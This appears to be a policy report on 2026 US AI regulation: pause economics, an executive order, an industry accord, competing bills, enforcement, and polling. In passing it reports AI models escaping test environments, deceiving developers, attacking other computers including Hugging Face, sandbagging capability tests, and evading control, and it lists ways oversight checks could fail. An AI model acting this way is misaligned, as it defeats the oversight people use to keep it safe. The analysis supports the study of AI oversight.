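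The AI Futures Project proposed a risk level of one percent a month because it doubts that one country acting alone could do much better while staying ahead of China. That level is far from safe. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

### A 12-month delay and an 8 percent risk

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tested whether a government could promise limits on both danger and delay. His model begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends when AI beats the top human experts at virtually all thinking work. Using figures from the AI Futures Project, he assumes that this transition takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. About three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

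The government promises that the hazard rate will never exceed 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Everything therefore has to happen within 30 months.

Limiting the hazard rate isn't enough by itself. If the rate stayed at 4.9 percent for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed, so a good plan has to stay far below the limit most of the time.

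Safety research makes that possible in the model. Companies normally use 5 percent of their compute for it, and each month of research at that level removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. If they used all their compute, they would have 20 times as much for safety but would learn only 2.7 times as fast. At that pace they could halve the danger every 2.9 months. Without any safety research, the danger from simply running the final AI would be 57 times the limit, so they would have to halve it almost six times, which would take at least 17.2 months.

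In Gan's main plan, companies stop making AI more capable for a year and use all their compute for safety research. Their compute doubles every six months, so after a year they have four times as much. Without the pause, they would have used half of their original compute to improve AI. That amount is now an eighth of their compute, so they can reach each level of capability exactly a year late while using the other seven eighths for safety.

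The plan achieves both promised results if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. The risk of catastrophe is 8 percent at that minimum and 2 percent at the productivity Gan assumes.

Over five years, customers would lose 13 percent of the value of the AI services they would otherwise have received, and they would receive no service at all for the first 30 months. The loss is only 13 percent because most of the value comes in the later years, when companies would have far more compute and better models. Companies would have to survive the first 30 months without selling anything, and one with Anthropic's debts to suppliers could hardly do that without public money.

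The government could choose a plan that sacrifices fewer services if it is confident that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes. Companies would work only on safety for 7.5 months, then devote 21 percent of their compute to making AI more capable, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. The loss would fall to 4.1 percent of services over five years, with a risk of 8 percent. Customers would still lose about half of their services in the first two years.

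Companies could also shift compute from customers to safety work without delaying new models. In his other paper, Gan estimates that doing this early could reduce a 75 percent risk to 51 percent, or a 25 percent risk to 14 percent. Over the 18-month period, customers would lose the equivalent of about two months of normal service. This would reduce the risk less than a year's delay would, but it would not help China catch up.

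Gan's service cost doesn't include people who would die because medical advances came late. At most about 0.7 percent of people would die this way in a one-year delay. The main plan lowers the chance that everyone dies or loses control by 67 percentage points, so the delay is clearly worthwhile on his assumptions. It would still be worthwhile if the starting risk were only 5 percent, as long as the plan removed most of that risk and people valued avoiding a loss of control about as much as avoiding death. The case for delay therefore depends more on whether safety research can reduce the risk than on the risk's exact size.

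### The productivity of safety research

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, so Gan worked backward from an estimate by the AI Futures Project. The project had guessed, "for the sake of example", that limiting risk could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause with ordinary safety research, and calculated that each month would have to remove 8.3 percent of later danger.

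The result is sensitive to that guess. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 65 percent instead of 40, the same method would give about 2.5 percent a month, and no plan could keep both of the government's promises. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, even spending all 30 months on safety is not enough. Between 57 and 69 percent, he doesn't know whether any plan would work.

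If safety research is less productive than expected, a limit on danger makes companies wait longer. With the simplest way of enforcing the limit, they would be 12 months late at the assumed productivity, 25 months late at half of it, and 52 months late at a quarter, by which time China would probably have overtaken them. Fixed shares of compute keep the delay at 12 months but let the danger rise. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down with fixed shares would raise the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because people would live with dangerous AI for longer.

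Gan also assumes that lessons from early models remain useful for later ones. If so, an early pause is best. A 12-month pause at the start, with the spare compute going to safety, lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Bostrom's later pause becomes better if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the earlier knowledge becomes useless. The best time to start is then about nine months in, but the advantage is small, with the risk falling to 27 percent compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. Waiting until the last two months or so is usually a mistake, because the AI is already very dangerous and little time remains for new knowledge to help.

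The 75 percent figure is also a judgment, and it is high. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which AI researchers typically answered 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk would make the promises easier to keep if the government left its limit unchanged, but not if it lowered the limit in proportion.

Companies could start to measure productivity by recording how often successive models break out of their test environments, deceive their developers or attack other computers, and how much each new safety method reduces those rates. They could then check whether a method that worked on one model still worked on the next. Even good results would leave some doubt, because a capable model might notice it was being tested, and fewer small failures don't necessarily mean a smaller chance of catastrophe.

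## June to December 2026: voluntary agreements, proposed laws and enforcement

Gan's plans need a government that can order AI companies to slow down. By early December 2026, Congress had not given the American government that power. The Trump administration relied on an executive order and a voluntary agreement, while members of Congress wrote bills that became much stricter between June and December.

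### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which concerns AI models' hacking ability, in June, two months after Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from general sale. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security agencies write classified tests, and a model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days. After that, the developer can give it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely.

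Secrecy makes some sense, because a developer that knew the tests could train its model to do badly on them. But the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The order also has no public criteria for trusted partners, although early access to the best hacking tool is very valuable to a company. The Federation of American Scientists wants government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the models, because these centres don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

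The order requests access from developers but does not require it, though in practice the administration seems to expect more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would bar the release of any advanced model without approval, and says this would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Even without a legal duty, companies have good reason to wait for approval, because the government buys their products and controls exports of the chips they use.

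The administration rejected "bureaucracies and centralized control" in February, but by December it was running something close to the licence that Altman proposed in 2023. An informal licence may stop a dangerous release as well as a legal one, but a company that the government turns down has no published standard to meet and no formal decision to challenge in court. The order's tests measure how well a model can hack, not whether it would escape its developer's control.

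### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control in the two-page document:

1. Controls inside the company monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover hacking and biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from breaking into other computers.
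2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone corrects any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", according to Basu. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves open whether the measures could later become law.

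It also had no dates until December 3, when the White House published some after a meeting between the companies and its Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadline for hiring them also falls, awkwardly, a month before the deadline for the standards they are to check.

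Voluntary promises can have some legal force. American regulators have punished companies for deceiving customers by breaking their own published privacy policies, and could try the same with a broken safety promise. That would be difficult with this accord, because each company writes its own standards and none of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

It is unclear whether the accord would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. An outside auditor might have noticed that OpenAI was monitoring its tests badly, and a report to the board could have bypassed the executives who dismissed the employees' warnings. But the attack happened even though OpenAI already had a safety committee with the power to stop a release, and such a committee can act only on the problems it is told about.

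### FRONTIER, the first detailed bill

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, they introduced a more detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act.

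The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer that also has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. The top tier, developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization", a private body that judges whether their precautions are good enough. This last requirement goes further than the Illinois law, whose auditors only check whether a company follows its own framework.

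The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

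OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack under California's SB 53 because nobody was hurt. It would probably have had to report it under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident even if no one is harmed. But the bill would not have let the secretary suspend the models without evidence that they were about to cause a far larger disaster. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, similarly concludes that officials would receive a lot of information but could act only on large events.

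The same week, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a second bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down.

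By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

In September three senators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the senators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

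Anthropic also drafted a bill, which Politico obtained and published in October. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

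Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. Part of the difference is that FRONTIER lets the secretary suspend a model first and defend the decision afterward. Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a court first, The Next Web reported in October. Even a week in court could be too long if a model were spreading across the internet.

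Anthropic replied that the bill contained the policies it had recommended since June. That is a reasonable defense of its consistency, but Amodei had said in September that events since the summer had changed his mind. A month later his company was still circulating the older and weaker plan. This fits regulatory capture theory, but Anthropic may also have needed time to rewrite a long legal document.

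On November 30 Amodei outlined a stricter law with five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. He still opposed a pause, which he considers impossible to achieve. He also considers it undesirable because AI has great benefits, authoritarian countries might build it first, and he believes companies can build it safely.

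### The December bills

Two bills from the first days of December, SAFE AI and MONITOR, were stricter than any earlier AI bill in Congress. A third bill was a revised version of FRONTIER.

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before anyone, including the company's own staff, used it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three and the first bill to deal directly with pacing. The federal testing centre could require companies to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs to developing a model, such as compute. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight,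 which would let it forbid AI research that runs without people.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had argued in September for putting "truly independent monitors" inside every AI company, including those that would not volunteer (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's name. The new version has no binding federal safety standards, but it would no longer override stronger state laws.

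| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | Limit on pace | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | Licensed private verifiers | Secretary of commerce, in an emergency | No | New ones forbidden on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Senate draft, September | In dispute | The government; companies could go to court | No | Overridden |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Registered private evaluators | The government, after persuading a court | No | Some overridden |
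| SAFE AI, December | Government evaluators inside companies | Secretary of commerce | Yes | Allowed |
| MONITOR, December | Private verifiers | The government, by refusing approval | No | Allowed |
| FRONTIER, December | Private verifiers | The government | No | Allowed |

The bills also differ on liability. SAFE AI would make a developer liable when its model does something unintended to an outsider, so a company in Hugging Face's position could recover its losses. The July FRONTIER Act relies on fines, which go to the government, and leaves ordinary liability law as it is. A developer's breach of the duty of care in the Senate draft might help an injured person prove negligence, depending on how the senators word that duty.

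The fines in FRONTIER alone would not deter a large developer. Most violations would cost up to $1 million each per day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $183 million a day, so one violation would cost it up to about half a percent of its revenue. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, or about 5 percent. The bill would also make it a crime to defy such an order willfully, and an executive is likely to care more about the risk of prison than about the fine.

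### Should Washington override the states?

In six months, the main House proposals went from suspending state laws to leaving them alone. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still wants a single national law. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026) argues that the United States has already learned from other digital technologies that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) recommends light rules that deal with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. It adds that anything heavier would have to survive a Trump veto, which takes two thirds of both houses.

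The burden of complying with different state laws is a weak objection to the frontier AI laws states have passed so far. California and New York use the same thresholds and cover only companies with large legal teams. If one state requires a report within 15 days and the other within 72 hours, a company can send both within 72 hours. The objection would be stronger if states began licensing models. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state would decide for everyone, including people who can't vote there.

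That is a good reason to have a national law, but not to replace strong state laws with a weak one. On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined organizations as different as Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies in asking the Senate to let states go further than Congress. They also wanted binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. In their view, the summer's incidents showed that voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

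### What an inspector can check

One objection applies to all these bills. A law against moving too fast does nothing if nobody can tell how fast a company is moving. Some kinds of limit are much easier to check than others:

| What the rule limits | What an inspector could check | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in one training run | Number of chips, electricity use, records of computing jobs | Better methods get more ability from the same compute |
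| Share of compute for making AI more capable | Records of computing jobs and research projects | Someone has to decide what counts as safety research |
| Use of new models in AI research | Records of which model handled each request | Staff could train an older model on the new one's answers |
| Research without human oversight | Records of who approved each change | People may approve changes they haven't read |
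| Growth in capability | The same tests, repeated on each model | A model may do badly on purpose, or the tests may miss a new ability |
| Chance of a catastrophe | The evidence behind an estimate | The estimate is a judgment |

Rules about compute are the easiest to enforce. A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the company keeps detailed records of it for its own purposes. An evaluator with the same access as an employee could compare those records with the electricity bill.

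In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building new data centres, to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. Compliance would be even easier to check, because a building that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. But the moratorium would not affect the chips that companies already have, or stop them from building abroad.

A rule about which models can do research is also fairly easy to check. The AI Futures Project suggested letting companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. Each request to a model leaves a record, so an inspector could search the research teams' records for the newest model's name. This answers part of Lorica's complaint that nobody can define recursive self-improvement, because the law could name the models that researchers may not use instead of defining the term.

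Human oversight is harder to enforce. Suppose the law requires a person to approve every change to the training code. If AI agents propose 500 changes in an eight-hour day, one reviewer has less than a minute for each. The records would show full compliance even though the reviewer had no time to check the changes properly. A regulator could limit how many changes each person approves in a day, or insert deliberate mistakes to see whether reviewers catch them.

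### What someone has to judge

Under the July FRONTIER Act, verifiers would accept a company's precautions if the model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. No record shows how large that risk is, and no existing test can tell a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth $100 billion but might kill all 340 million Americans. At the $10 million per life that American agencies use, a 1 in 100 chance of that is an expected loss of $34 trillion, so the model fails. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $34 billion and the model passes.

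The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP* (2026) found a similar problem in OpenAI's own proposal for a federal law. The proposal's most important requirements, such as tests for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. The institute thinks OpenAI presented a sequence of steps as a list of duties, because developers can't report comparable results until somebody has worked out how to measure them.

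People draw opposite conclusions from the lack of good tests. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, cites this lack to argue for licensing private verifiers instead of having the government do all the testing. Policy Gradients adds that a law with detailed technical standards would soon be out of date, whereas private specialists can compete to develop better methods. Someone more worried about AI could answer that a company shouldn't release a system nobody knows how to test.

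The choice between a licence and an emergency order matters most when the evidence is unclear. MONITOR requires the company to get approval, so a model stays off the market while doubt remains, whereas FRONTIER lets the company continue unless the secretary can justify a suspension. People who think catastrophe is unlikely will prefer FRONTIER, because most of the models a licence delayed would have been harmless. Those who think it likely will prefer a licence, even knowing that officials will sometimes be wrong.

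Private verifiers also have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's draft would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. But an evaluator may still hesitate to fail an important model for fear of not being hired again. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

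The U.S. House of Representatives bill has several protections against this. A verifier would have to prove its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and could lose the licence if models it approved turned out to have inadequate precautions. Congress's audit office would also report every year on whether verifiers were still independent. But the threat of losing a licence works only if bad verification leads to failures that people can see and survive. It would be safer for the government to assign verifiers to companies and collect the fees, so that no company could choose a lenient verifier.

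### Too few experts, and who they answer to

Anthropic has advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, as Karpf noted, while most American civil servants earn less than $200,000. Matching that pay would not cost the country much, since ten evaluators at each of the six companies that signed the accord would cost $24 million a year. Hiring rules and the small number of qualified people are bigger obstacles than money. A regulator, a private verifier, METR and the companies would all be hiring from the same few hundred specialists.

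*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another online analysis, objects that the July bill gives little attention to the body that would enforce it. A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, licensing verifiers and which changes to a model count as substantial, while also hiring the staff.

SAFE AI would make the Commerce Department's existing testing centre much more powerful. The centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the administration began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In November the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)).

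A White House that can influence the tests could press the centre to approve a dangerous model because it wanted good economic news or feared losing ground to China. It could also delay the products of a company it disliked. Anthropic has reason to fear this, since Axios has described Amodei as a villain to many of Trump's supporters. SAFE AI would let the centre limit how fast a company grows, and a small change in that limit could be worth billions of dollars to a rival.

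FRONTIER protects companies better against such abuse by requiring written findings, short orders and a hearing. It would also make its emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. That might end the informal approvals that companies now seem to need, and so weaken control over releases for the sake of due process. A law could combine strong powers with good protections if the centre's director served a fixed term and had to publish the reasons for each decision, except secrets that would help an attacker.

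These difficulties show that the easiest rules to enforce are limits on compute and on the use of new models, while the danger people care about has to be estimated by somebody they may not trust. They don't show that AI rules are unenforceable in general. A regulator could apply the simple limits all the time and use its judgment only to decide when to tighten or relax them. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable speed limit works in much the same way.

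### Eighteen months

Even a good law may come too late. Under SAFE AI, the secretary of commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would apply from September 2028. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, 18 months bring as much progress on well-specified tasks as three years did before. Gan's model assumes that the whole transition to superhuman AI takes 18 months at full speed.

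The July FRONTIER Act is only a little faster, with safety frameworks and audits due a year after it becomes law. Both bills give officials time to write rules and hear objections, and companies time to prepare. This work can take longer than planned. The EU postponed part of its AI Act partly because the technical standards were late.

Some duties need less preparation than others, though. Keeping records of computing jobs, reporting incidents and giving evaluators office space and system access don't require new science. Six companies have promised to hire auditors within three months of signing a two-page accord. Congress could make duties like these apply within 60 days and leave only the safety standards for later. Evaluators would then have more than a year of experience inside the companies by the time they had to enforce those standards.

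### Checking an agreement between countries

Evaluators can work inside an American company because American law can require it to admit them. Nobody can force a foreign government to admit them, so a treaty on the pace of AI needs other ways to catch cheating.

Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show accurately how many chips it holds. Epoch AI's high estimate for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia was about four times its low estimate, so inspectors would have to go inside. Nuclear treaties provide a precedent, as New START let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's forces up to 18 times a year. Counting chips is no harder than counting warheads, but inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were computing, without learning a company's or an army's secrets. Unlike a warhead, a chip has more than one use, and the same one can answer customers' questions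 in the morning and train a forbidden model at night.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose relies on inspections of this kind. By a rough calculation, a secret site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about nine and a half months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American laws. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run typically gets about 40 percent of that. The site would use around 14 megawatts, about as much as 12,000 American homes. A country could hide a site that size inside a factory, though the builders, engineers and chip suppliers would all know something about it.

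An agreement deters this kind of cheating only if inspectors are likely to find the site before the run is finished. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was based on the same reasoning. Its limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so other countries would have time to respond.

With AI, the time a secret site needs shrinks as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a training run that takes the site nine and a half months today could take under five months next year and about five weeks in three years. Inspectors who need six months to find a hidden site would catch the run today but miss it a year from now. The countries would have to keep lowering the limit on unmonitored chips and inspect smaller and smaller sites to enforce it.

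## 2023 to 2026: what voters say and what political money supports

Members of Congress are more likely to pass strict AI rules if they think voters want them. Since 2023, polls have consistently found that most Americans want more regulation of AI. But few voters choose a candidate because of AI, and most poll questions don't mention the drawbacks of the rules.

### Safety or speed

In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, 9 percent chose speed and the rest were unsure. Among Democrats, 88 percent chose the rules, as did 79 percent of Republicans.

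A blunter question in September 2026 had a similar result. *Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters online, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Seventy-six percent chose safety and 12 percent chose innovation. Even among Republicans, safety led by 73 percent to 18. The poll ran on September 15 and 16, just after Amodei had asked for a slowdown and Trump had rejected one, so many respondents had probably heard both arguments that week.

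Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* that voters in those two states, both of which Trump won in 2024, preferred safety measures to winning the AI race. In December the news site Transformer reported that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

The majority is smaller when pollsters ask about what the government will do. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough, 21 percent said too far and 21 percent were unsure. Some people who want safety rules evidently don't trust the government to write good ones. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans most trust independent experts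 outside the government and the industry to regulate AI.

### How the wording changes the answer

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. In each poll, between 55 and 77 percent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each pollster worded the question differently. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), written for Semafor, describes a sixth poll, in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

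Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run with the Associated Press, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. In the same survey, 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. In *Trump and AI*, only 52 percent disapproved, but 29 percent said they were not sure. The two samples differ, but some people without a firm opinion probably pick a side when "not sure" isn't offered as an answer.

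Most voters prefer caution to speed even when China is mentioned. In a 2024 poll reported by Time, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign enemies, which few people would oppose, and someone could choose that answer because they fear China.

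Most Americans want both AI safety rules and a national lead in AI. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80 percent of the same sample wanted safety rules even if they slowed AI development, at least 59 percent gave both answers. They didn't say which they would give up if the country couldn't have both. The public may put safety first, since about 8 in 10 adults in AP-NORC's survey thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

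Protecting workers was about as popular as keeping AI under human control. This makes the demand for "regulation" harder to interpret, because a law to prevent loss of control would not help a truck driver who fears losing his job to a self-driving truck. Trump's supporters also disagree about how AI will affect jobs. In *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), 51 percent of his voters outside the MAGA movement expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, compared with 42 percent of those inside it.

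In a poll of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, but a year later *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters in another survey opposed companies building superintelligence.

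Poll questions that offer a choice between rules and no rules are the least informative, because hardly anyone in the debate wants no regulation. Even the main political group against strict rules is asking for a national law. Given this choice, 81 percent in toss-up House districts wanted guardrails on AI and 8 percent wanted no regulation, according to AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*.

Preemption is closer to a real decision before Congress. The conservative Institute for Family Studies (2026) asked voters about it three times in 2025 and found large majorities in both parties against overriding state AI laws. In November 2025, opponents of adding preemption to the defense bill outnumbered supporters by three to one. The same bill could be described as replacing "50 different rulebooks" with one national standard, and that wording would probably have made preemption look more popular.

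### Has opinion changed?

Comparing one pollster's answers over time avoids most of these problems, as long as the question stays the same.

| Pollster and question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI | 52% (2023) | 50% (2025) |
| YouGov: wants more regulation of the AI industry | 57% (2023) | 72% (September 2024) |
| Fox News: extremely or very worried about AI | 56% (2023) | 63% (December 2025) |
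| Navigator: wants more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |

The YouGov figures come from *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection of polls compiled by Public Citizen, which favors regulation. The memo also reports that AI was the industry Americans most wanted to regulate, out of 40 that YouGov asked about. Fox News found that worry had grown most among liberals and voters under 30, by 13 points each, although young people use AI the most.

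Pew's measure had already jumped from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared. It then stopped rising, but demand for regulation kept growing. The attacks by AI models in the summer of 2026 may explain part of the latest increase, but Navigator's two surveys are ten months apart and much else happened between them.

### What the polls prove

People who doubt these polls point out that AI is far down voters' list of concerns. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire notes that AI did not appear in Gallup's latest tracking poll of the most important issues, though he expects it to dominate the 2028 presidential election. Navigator found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but still rank it below inflation and the economy.

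Yet Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 percent of voters call it essential or important for the 2028 candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Both results can be true. If every voter ranked AI as the third most important issue, none would name it as the most important, but close to 100 percent would say it mattered. A politician who ignored AI would then lose few votes, even though nearly all voters cared about it.

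Voters also know little about what they are supporting. In a 1970s experiment in Cincinnati, about a third of the people interviewed gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. Probably far fewer than 66 percent of Americans could explain the difference between an audit and a licence, and their survey answers don't show which they would choose.

Pollsters ask almost nothing about trade-offs. Spending 1 percent of American GDP on AI safety would cost about $860 per person per year. Support would surely be lower if pollsters asked people to pay that, or to wait an extra year for a cancer drug. People who don't expect to gain much from faster AI can answer "more slowly" without feeling that they are giving anything up.

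But these questions also leave out the risks of moving fast. Gallup did not tell people that some AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 10 percent, and doing so would probably have made the rules more popular. Voters also don't know what it costs to certify an airliner, but few people think Congress should therefore ignore their wish for safe planes. Voters can reasonably choose the goal and leave the method to people who study it.

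Polls by pollsters with very different politics are good evidence that Americans put safety ahead of speed when they have to choose. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from a company conservatives often cite, found that nearly two thirds of voters want the government to regulate AI. But such polls are poor evidence of support for any particular bill, and they can't show how much growth voters would give up.

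Neither party has a clear lead with voters on AI yet. On September 15, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more on the issue. A week later Rasmussen found a large advantage for Democrats, and in AP-NORC's survey few people thought either party was better.

### Who paid for the campaigns

When most voters care only a little about an issue, well-funded groups can have more influence. Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it to candidates, fought over AI in 2026. Each network had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

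Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group's biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic, which gave it $20 million in February 2026.

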